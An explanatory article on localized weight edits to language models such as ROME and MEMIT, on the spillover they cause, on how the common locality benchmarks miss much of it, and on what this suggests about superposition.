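# Side effects of localized weight edits and what they reveal about superposition

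## What is a localized weight edit, and what is superposition?

A localized weight edit changes a small, chosen set of a language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in order to alter one fact or a short list of facts. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used an editing method named ROME to make GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million weights, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit worked, but when a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then went on to "Obama was born in", the edited model continued with "Rome", even though Obama's birthplace had not been edited and is unrelated to the museum's location. A change like this, in an output that should have stayed the same, is called spillover.

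Researchers edit weights to correct outdated facts, because an edit takes seconds and retraining a large model is expensive. They also use edits as experiments on how a network stores what it has learned. If changing one matrix changes one fact and little else, the fact probably depends on that matrix in some orderly way. When an edit also changes other behavior, those side effects make it a worse correction but may help show how the network stores information. One proposed explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) calls superposition the fundamental reason why long series of edits ruin a model.

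### Facts and the layers that supply them

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, and the fact it changes is called the target fact. Researchers use a narrow but testable definition of knowledge, which counts a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the object after a prompt that expresses the subject and relation, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

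A GPT-type model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, the hidden state, for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) both add to the hidden state. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP processes each token on its own. The MLP multiplies its input by a first matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activations of the layer's neurons, and multiplies these activations by a second matrix. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

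*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea that this layer works as a store of keys and values. In this account, each neuron's key, its row of the first matrix, responds to some pattern in the text, and its value, its row of the second matrix, favours certain next words. Graduate students examined the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 keys, sampled from the 65,536 in a 16-layer model. They found at least one pattern for every key and an average of 3.6 per key. For example, one key in the top layer responded to text about television shows.

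The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's strongest trigger in at most about 3.5 percent of cases, which is thousands of times better than chance. In the lower layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 percent of examples, the top-ranked word of the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked word of any individual value.

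*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, keeps this idea but defines keys and values differently. Its key k is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters the second matrix, W, and its value is the vector that W returns, v = Wk. Most later work on edits uses the words in this sense. The paper treats W as a linear associative memory, a model of memory that dates from 1972. If the columns of a matrix K are many keys and the columns of V are the matching values, then W is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V. Such a matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for at most as many keys as the keys have dimensions, and with more keys it has to approximate.

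### How ROME edits one fact

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to choose which layer Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) should edit. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) gets right and ran the model on each prompt three ways. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the clean run, then measured how much of the lost probability returned.

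The effect was strong at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, as expected. It was also strong in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. At that token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. Meng and colleagues therefore edit the MLP at layer 18, the centre of the MLP effect, although *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between the locations tracing identifies and those where edits work.

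The editor next computes the key by feeding the model text that ends in the subject's name and recording the neuron activations at the name's last token. Preceding words shift these activations somewhat, so ROME averages over 20 runs with different random prefixes. Removing the prefixes slightly lowered a combined score for success, paraphrase and locality (how well the edit preserves unrelated outputs), from 89.2 to 86.1. GPT models process text from left to right, so in "The Louvre is located in" the key is set before the relation appears. One key therefore serves every fact about the Louvre, and the new value has to change the city without changing other facts about the museum.

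ROME finds that value by gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks. It adjusts a vector until the model predicts "Rome" whenever the vector replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "The Louvre is a", so that the model still treats the Louvre as the same kind of thing. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights.

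The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

- W is the second matrix of the chosen MLP before the edit, and W′ is the same matrix afterwards.
- k is the subject's key.
- C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons tends to be active together. The columns of K should be the keys of everything the layer stores, which nobody knows, so Meng and colleagues estimate C (up to a scale factor that cancels out of the update) from 100,000 keys. They collect these from all the tokens of Wikipedia articles, whether or not a token names a subject.
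- Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk), where v is the new value. This column vector is the gap between the value one wants and the value the matrix returns now, divided by a single number.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name. The division in Λ makes the edit exact. Multiplying W′ by k gives the old output Wk plus Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The second term equals v − Wk, so the total is v.

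Many other matrices would also return v for k. ROME's formula gives the one that least increases the total squared error on the old pairs, assuming that W was already the best fit to them. If C were the identity matrix, the added row would point along k, and the output for every other key would change in proportion to that key's dot product with k. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, C⁻¹, gives less weight to the directions in which ordinary keys are large, so the update depends more on what is unusual about this subject. Minimizing the total error still allows errors on particular keys, and these errors are the starting point for calculating spillover.

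The procedure takes about two seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 XL. Each edit changes a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" have different subjects and therefore different keys, so changing both takes two edits.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts in a batch. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs, found by solving one least-squares problem with a setting for how much the old pairs count. It spreads the resulting change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). In a fine-tuning edit, gradient descent adjusts the weights of one layer directly until the model gives the new object, sometimes with a cap on how far any weight may move.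 This method has no separate key or covariance step.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, use the common name "locate-then-edit" for ROME, MEMIT and their descendants. Many of these methods minimize a version of the same sum, in which one term penalizes error on the new fact and the other penalizes changes for a sample of background keys.

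### Features that share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as text being in French or a picture containing a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that features are hard to define satisfactorily, but uses the definition of a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper usually models a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

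Each neuron is one axis of that space. If features lined up with the axes, we could interpret a network one neuron at a time, but often they appear not to. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network has too few of them to give each feature its own. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If the directions for different features can overlap slightly, a network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons.

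Elhage and colleagues built very small networks to find out when this happens. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, fewer than n, by computing h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. This W is a different matrix from the one in ROME. b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

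With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depends on sparsity. When every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represents only the two most important features, however sparse the data are.

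Suppose the pentagon's directions have length 1 and the offsets are zero. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.31, and directions two places apart have one of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the network computes 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, and a slightly negative offset would reduce the 0.31 values. Any positive value that remains for an absent feature is interference.

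If instead features 1 and 3 are both present, they mostly cancel because they point in nearly opposite directions. Each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.62, so the network's output indicates the wrong feature.

Overlap therefore helps only if such coincidences are rare. When each of the five features is present in 10 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 8 percent of inputs. At 1 percent each, they coincide in about one input in a thousand. Errors on important features also do more harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

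For inputs with one active feature, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as two competing sums. One falls as the network represents more features. The other adds up Iⱼ · ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)² over all pairs of features, where Iⱼ is the importance of feature j, so it penalizes every positive overlap that the offset doesn't remove. In a smaller model with two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from ignoring a feature to overlapping it with the other, or to giving it the whole dimension, as sparsity and importance change. These results come from toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

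### What polysemantic neurons do and do not establish

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. A network with enough dimensions for all its features could still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise from regularization (a training penalty that favours simple solutions) or from noise. A polysemantic neuron on its own is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

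Researchers who suspect superposition often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. They hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. For MLP layers, it is unclear whether this is better than using plain neurons, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

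Criticism of the case for superposition in real networks grew in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard examples, including InceptionV1. The first researchers to study that model could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. With later architectural improvements, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret, a change that a shortage of neurons alone can't easily explain. Shone and Dunlap (2026) then studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,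 so facts are spread across neurons even if those neurons are easy to interpret.

Not everyone considers it settled whether each neuron has one job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. These results show how many neurons take part in a prediction, but are weaker evidence about whether each neuron has one job.

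Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds) but not among MLP neurons. The location matters a good deal for edits because a ROME key is a vector of MLP neuron activations, while the value goes into the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, two subjects' keys may still overlap, but more likely because the subjects have something in common and so activate some of the same neurons.

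### Spillover and ripple effects

Some facts ought to change along with the target fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, it should also add the fact that Jack is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Formally, the ripple effect of an edit is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. This set can be large. For example, moving Rome to France changes the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city, among many other facts.

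Another of their examples includes both kinds of fact. Suppose an edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The model should then name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since both phrases refer to Prince. These changed answers are ripple effects. Tyka Nelson should remain a sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same person. A change to either of these facts is spillover.

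Text from edited models also shows the difference. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland. After a ROME edit, the model placed Loch Lomond near the island, which is broadly consistent with the new fact. After a fine-tuning edit with a cap on weight changes, the model described the island as a campus that was home to the University of Edinburgh's medical school, which doesn't follow from the island being in Scotland.

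Spillover can also affect other subjects. When the same researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, KE and MEND, two editors that rely on a trained helper network, also changed physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine. ROME left Millikan's field as astronomy, the unedited model's incorrect answer. However, the Louvre edit that changed Obama's birthplace to Rome also used ROME.

The distinction between the two kinds of change is not always clear. For example, the *Mona Lisa* hangs in the Louvre. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, either the painting is now in Rome too or it no longer hangs in the Louvre, and neither conclusion follows from the edit alone. Cohen and colleagues keep the problem manageable by writing rules for each relation by hand and testing only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. Usage in the literature also blurs the distinction. *ChainEdit*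 (2025), for example, uses "ripple effects" for both the consequences an editor wants and harmful changes in irrelevant knowledge.

An ideal edit would have all of its ripple effects and no spillover. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that the methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to change the facts that follow from it. An edit that moves Rome to France can leave the Colosseum in Italy and also disturb a fact about an unrelated person.

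## How is spillover measured, and how much of it do the tests miss?

Researchers can't check everything a model knows after each edit, so they check a sample of prompts whose answers should stay the same. The usual locality score is the share of those answers that are unchanged, averaged over many edits. This score depends on which prompts are sampled and what counts as unchanged, and the common tests differ in both.

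### Four standard tests

The oldest of the common tests uses zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset from 2017. Each record contains a fact to edit, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated question, such as "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", with the stored answer "Hugo Weaving". To score the model, researchers usually feed it the question together with the stored answer and count how many of the answer's tokens it ranks as most likely at their positions. They call this teacher forcing because the model sees each correct token before predicting the next.

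Meng and colleagues already doubted this score in 2022. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 percent, and after edits by seven methods it scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent. The researchers explained that the unrelated questions cover a huge range of topics, whereas damage is most likely among closely related subjects.

They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false edits, so that the model gives the new object a low probability before the edit. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Its ten neighbourhood prompts concern other people whose mother tongue is French, for example "The native language of Montesquieu is". The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". This score did separate the methods. Fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2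 XL had lowered the score on zsRE by only one point, but it cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 40.4 percent. ROME cut it only to 75.4 percent. At the time, this looked like good evidence that ROME's edits were precise.

In 2023, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues introduced CounterFact+, which adds the edited statement to the start of each original prompt. The prompt about Montesquieu, for example, now begins with "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The added sentence makes the model process the edited subject, so the new value is already in its hidden states when it reaches Montesquieu. On GPT-J, ROME's neighbourhood score was 0.79 with the original prompts and 0.33 with the new ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, perhaps because models tend to repeat text from the prompt, so the edit accounts for only part of the drop. But the gap between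 the edited and unedited models grew from 0.04 to 0.30, and the original test had missed most of it.

The ranking of methods also changed. Of three methods tested on GPT-J, MEMIT scored best with the original prompts, while fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes scored best with the new ones.

The neighbourhood score also misses some changes because it uses the probabilities of only two words. If an edit made "Italian" the model's top answer for Montesquieu, the prompt would still pass as long as "French" stayed above "English". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also compared the whole next-word distribution before and after the edit, using KL divergence (defined below). Switching from the original prompts to the new ones raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT.

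RippleEdits, from Cohen and colleagues, measures ripple effects as well as spillover. Half of its 4,000 edits are real facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, a public database, and the rest are false facts about random or popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test queries of six kinds. Four kinds test facts that should change with the edit, and two test for spillover into facts that should stay the same, such as the name of Prince's mother after an edit to Prince's siblings.

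This test has a stricter baseline than the earlier ones. Cohen and colleagues drop queries that the model answered wrongly before the edit and edits that failed to change their target fact. They count an answer as correct if any of the object's known names appears in the first 20 tokens the model writes. Because of the filtering, GPT-2 XL answered every query about the subject's other relations correctly before the edit. It answered 37.6 percent correctly after ROME edits and 39.1 percent after MEMIT edits.

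Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers that GPT-2 XL gave after ROME edits. In 27 percent, the model gave the original answer when it should have changed it. In 31 percent it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in 42 percent it named a wrong object or wrote something irrelevant. So when a ripple effect is missing, the edit has often changed the output to something wrong rather than left it unchanged.

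Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7 percent were right before the edit and wrong after it. AlphaEdit, a recent method designed to protect existing knowledge, had the highest rate of such losses, at 71.2 percent.

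### What the accuracy scores count

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues published a detailed critique of the zsRE and CounterFact scores. They argue that locality is a relation between the model before the edit and the model after it. The standard scores leave out the original model and compare the edited model's output with an answer stored in the dataset.

The model may never have given the dataset's stored answer, even before the edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another model, GPT-5-nano, judge whether each reply agreed with the dataset. Only about 33 percent did, compared with 51 percent for a version of CounterFact. On the remaining questions, the test checks whether the edit preserved an answer that the model wasn't giving before.

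Exact-match scoring also marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the dataset's, as with "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology." Llama's replies agreed with the dataset on 33 percent of zsRE questions, but only 0.5 percent of those replies matched the stored answer token for token.

Teacher forcing is more lenient, but it gives credit for tokens the model can guess from the earlier part of the answer. Once a model has seen "Massachusetts", it can easily predict "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was. Llama ranked 37.6 percent of the stored answer's tokens first on questions where its own reply disagreed with the dataset, and 40.6 percent where its reply agreed. A score that differs by only three points between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't know is unlikely to show when an edit destroys a fact. CounterFact's two-way comparison has a milder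 form of the same problem, as the unedited Llama passed 81.2 percent of the prompts where it disagreed with the dataset.

### Comparing a model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the stored answers and comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit. They do this at the last token of the query, just before the answer begins, with two measures:

KL = Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / P\*(w) )

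top-k agreement = |S ∩ S\*| / k

- P(w) is the probability that the unedited model gives to w as the next token, and P\*(w) is the edited model's probability for the same token. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
- S is the set of the unedited model's k most probable tokens, and S\* is the same set for the edited model. Top-1 agreement, averaged over many queries, is the share of queries on which the model's first choice stays the same.

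KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose that, for the Montesquieu prompt, an edit lowers "French" from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises "English" from 0.10 to 0.40, with everything else unchanged. The neighbourhood score and top-1 agreement both count this prompt as preserved, because "French" is still the most likely token. KL divergence detects the shift, with a value of 0.24. Top-k agreement is less sensitive here but easier to interpret, because it is a percentage.

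To compare old and new measures, Liu and colleagues needed edits that differed in a known way. They used MEMIT's setting for how much the old key-value pairs count, written λ, which is normally 15,000. They made 2,000 edits in one batch and repeated this with λ between 1,500,000 (strong protection of other facts) and 150 (weak protection). On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the zsRE locality questions gave these results:

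| λ | Exact answer (%) | Answer tokens, teacher forcing (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.3 | 41.1 | 0.918 | 49.5 |
| 150,000 | 5.8 | 46.5 | 3.943 | 17.0 |
| 15,000 | 6.4 | 45.8 | 4.783 | 13.2 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 5.018 | 5.6 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 23.9 | 4.755 | 4.5 |

When protection weakened from 1,500,000 to 150,000, both accuracy scores rose, while top-1 agreement fell from 49.5 to 17.0 percent. Most of the edited models score higher than the original model on accuracy, even though these scores are meant to measure how well the original model's knowledge is preserved. The teacher-forcing score falls clearly below its starting point only at the weakest setting.

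The rise in accuracy is probably due to format. Each of the 2,000 edits pushes a chat model to follow a question directly with a short answer, which is also the form of the answers in zsRE. This would also lower top-1 agreement, because a model that used to begin its reply with "The" and now begins with "Hugo" has a different first choice, even though it may still name the actor as accurately as before. The results on the CounterFact version fit this explanation. Its prompts are unfinished sentences, which leave less room for a change of format, and the same weakening of λ lowered Qwen's top-1 agreement only from 92.4 to 74.5 percent. So the 17.0 percent on zsRE is good evidence that the edits changed the model's behavior widely, but it doesn't mean that the model lost 83 percent of its other facts. That figure also reflects all 2,000 edits together, and a single edit would do much less.

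The choice of measure matters when researchers compare editing methods. RLEdit, which uses a trained helper network, reduced Llama's teacher-forcing score on zsRE only from 38.6 to 36.7 percent, but the edited model kept its original first choice on fewer than 2 percent of the questions. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten methods on zsRE and on the CounterFact version, then measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama, τ averaged 0.10 with the accuracy scores and 0.82 with the new measures. A published claim that one method has better locality than another may therefore depend mostly on the choice of dataset.

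The new measures cover only the first token of the answer, so they miss an edit that leaves "Massachusetts" in place and changes what comes after it. They are also justified partly by how closely they follow λ, but λ controls how much the edited layers' outputs change for a sample of background keys, which is not quite the same as how many facts survive. Even so, other researchers have begun to use them, and Huang and colleagues report both new measures alongside the older scores.

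### When the new answer turns up elsewhere

Better scoring doesn't help if the test prompts miss the places where spillover occurs. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts on which an edited model wrongly answers with the new object. For example, after an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. They call this editing overfit and attribute it to the training objective, which rewards the new object after the edited prompt but does little to limit it to that prompt.

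Their benchmark, EVOKE, has four kinds of question designed to bring this out. The list below gives the average probability that GPT-J assigned to the new object, before and after ROME edits, although it was the wrong answer in every case:

- Questions that need a second step, such as the one about the founder's college: from 0.27 to 41.03 percent.
- Other questions about the same subject, such as "When was Microsoft founded?": from 0.63 to 54.15 percent.
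- Unrelated questions with the new fact placed in front, as in CounterFact+: from 4.60 to 26.13 percent.
- The same relation for a different subject, such as "Who is the founder of Amazon?": from 0.31 to 2.51 percent.

The last kind corresponds to CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The standard locality test therefore uses the kind of question on which the new object intrudes least after a ROME edit, and it has no prompts about the edited subject's other properties. This helps explain why ROME scored within three points of the unedited model on CounterFact in 2022 but did badly on RippleEdits a year later. Plain fine-tuning showed a different pattern, raising the new object's probability to 56.46 percent even for different subjects.

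The two-step questions also show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. After ROME edits, the probability of the correct answer rose from 5.20 to 17.96 percent, so the model had taken in something of the new fact's consequences. But the new object's probability rose much further, and the share of questions on which the correct answer was more likely than the new object fell from 94 to 35 percent. (Unusual confidence in the new object is also one of the signs by which an edit can give itself away.)

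EVOKE is still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) chose it partly because its questions are complete sentences, closer to what people ask in practice. The paper criticizes other datasets for prompts such as "The occupation of the author of [long book title] is", which steer the model toward one particular continuation.

An edited model can give the new answer even when the target fact's own prompt is negated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made the Darrieux edit and then gave the model "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should avoid "English" here. They tested nine editing methods on sets of 2,000 edits. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and CounterFact, the model produced the new object on 95.6 percent of the plain prompts and 73.1 percent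 of the negated ones. When they instead trained the edit on "is not English" and tested with "is", the model produced the new object 83.0 percent of the time.

They conclude that edits attach the new object to the subject's name regardless of the rest of the sentence, much as an adversarial attack exploits a shortcut in an image classifier. But their results vary between datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, another dataset of false facts, all nine methods gave the new object on only 4 to 8 percent of the negated prompts with Llama, so something about the relations or the phrasing must matter. Language models can also handle negation badly without any edit, so a fair comparison requires measuring how often the unedited model completes "is not" with "French".

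The second test, which avoids negation, asks the edited model to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After a successful edit, the answer should always be "true". With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and CounterFact, the model produced the new object on 93.4 percent of the ordinary prompts but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. The new fact appears too rarely in this test, although it appears too often on negated prompts. Both results make sense if the edit mainly raises the probability of a particular word after a particular name. In that case, many edits counted as successful haven't changed the fact in the ordinary sense, and the spillover may be more a preference for a word than a belief.

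### Testing between the prompts

All of these tests rely on lists of prompts that somebody wrote or generated from templates. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to get past such lists by adding random noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model's first layer. Their test, EVK-Bench, starts from 2,000 CounterFact prompts and adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. This gives 6,000 inputs that lie near an edited fact but needn't correspond to any text. Each noisy input is run through the model before and after editing, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two final hidden states, where 100 means that they point in the same direction.

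A second score does the same for 5,000 ordinary prompts, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien is a native speaker of". These come from a part of CounterFact that lists subjects for whom the new object was already the right answer. Here are results for GPT-J after 1,000 edits:

| | zsRE locality (%) | CounterFact neighbourhood score (%) | Similarity, noisy inputs | Similarity, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
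| Unedited | 27.01 | 83.88 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 26.99 | 50.64 | 55.45 | 57.27 |
| MEMIT | 27.99 | 70.82 | 83.73 | 75.70 |
| AlphaEdit | 28.31 | 78.64 | 87.13 | 83.36 |

A thousand ROME edits appear harmless on zsRE, although by the other measures they had drastically changed the model's internal states. CounterFact detects the damage, and on GPT-J it ranks the three methods in the same order as the noisy inputs do. The rankings differ on Llama-3-8B, where AlphaEdit beat MEMIT by seven points on CounterFact but the two scored almost the same on the noisy inputs (83.30 and 83.67).

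Some of the change that EVK-Bench detects is probably intended. If the noise is small, a noisy version of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" still means roughly the same thing, so the edited model should respond to it differently than the original model does. The score can't separate this intended change from spillover. A lower cosine similarity also doesn't show whether any answer changed, since two hidden states can differ considerably and still lead to the same next word. The scores on ordinary prompts avoid the first problem because those prompts are about other people. Those scores fell by similar or larger amounts, so it is hard to attribute the whole drop on EVK-Bench to the edited facts themselves.

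### What a locality score establishes

A good CounterFact score shows that, for other subjects that share the old object, the edited model almost always still rates the old object as more likely than the new one. That rules out the crudest damage, such as a model that now gives everyone English as a mother tongue. The score provides very little evidence about the edited subject's other properties, or about changes that don't affect which of the two objects is more likely.

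A good average also doesn't guarantee that any particular edit had no side effects. If an edit changes the answer for 5 percent of a subject's neighbours, and the ten prompts are a random sample of those neighbours, all ten will still pass about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Averaging over thousands of edits precisely estimates the typical damage to this kind of fact, but someone who has made a single correction wants to know what that correction damaged.

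Effects on more distant facts are even harder to test. Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France shouldn't affect the population of Poland, and that their benchmark doesn't check this. There are too many such facts to test, and there is no automatic way to decide which of them an edit should change. Comparing a model's outputs before and after an edit makes it easier to test many more prompts, because it requires no stored answers, but somebody still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

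These gaps limit what measured spillover can reveal about how a network stores facts. A model can score high on accuracy even if almost every output changed slightly, so a high score doesn't show that the network stores its facts separately. A low score can come from a new value so strong that it overwhelms the rest of the sentence, which would happen even if no two facts shared any weights. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which facts changed and how closely their keys resemble the edited one.

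## Which facts change when one fact is edited?

Editing one fact is most likely to accidentally change other facts about the same subject. The clearest evidence comes from small models trained only on a list of invented facts, because researchers can check every fact on the list before and after an edit instead of only a sample.

### Sharing a subject and sharing a relation

In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) generated two such lists, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. They tretated each list as a graph, in which every fact is a labelled link from a subject to an object. In the random graph, every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked, so most entities have similar numbers of links. In the power-law graph, a few entities have many links and most have few, which is closer to real knowledge.

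Every entity and relation has five interchangeable single-token names, so a fact is three tokens long. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on 20 percent of the possible wordings. The models then completed at least 99 percent of all wordings correctly, so nearly every mistake after an edit is due to the edit. Causal tracing pointed to the MLP in the first layer, so the researchers used ROME there to replace one fact's object with a different entity.

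The table gives the share of facts that survived. The last column uses a weaker test, like the one in CounterFact, in which the old object only has to remain more probable than the new one.

| Graph | Layers | Same relation, answer kept (%) | Same subject, answer kept (%) | Same subject, old object above new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 99.96 | 57.24 | 76.76 |
| Random | 12 | 99.75 | 39.58 | 89.82 |
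| Random | 24 | 99.05 | 35.92 | 83.98 |
| Power-law | 6 | 99.86 | 47.57 | 82.70 |
| Power-law | 12 | 99.93 | 24.82 | 82.25 |
| Power-law | 24 | 99.80 | 16.53 | 48.92 |

After an edit, the models almost always kept facts that had the same relation but a different subject, which are the kind that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test. They kept other facts about the edited subject in 57 percent of cases at best and 17 percent at worst, and deeper models lost more of them.

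The last two columns show that in the 12-layer power-law model, the old object stayed above the new one for 82 percent of same-subject facts, but the model gave the right answer for only 25 percent. A third entity had therefore displaced the right answer for at least 57 percent of these facts, so most of the damage in that model was confusion about the subject.

The edits also usually failed to carry over to restatements of the same fact. In the 24-layer random-graph model, ROME installed the new object almost every time for the exact wording it was given. When the prompt used another name for the same relation, the model gave the new object in only 17 percent of cases. Yet the same edits changed 64 percent of the subject's other facts, which were unrelated to the edited one.

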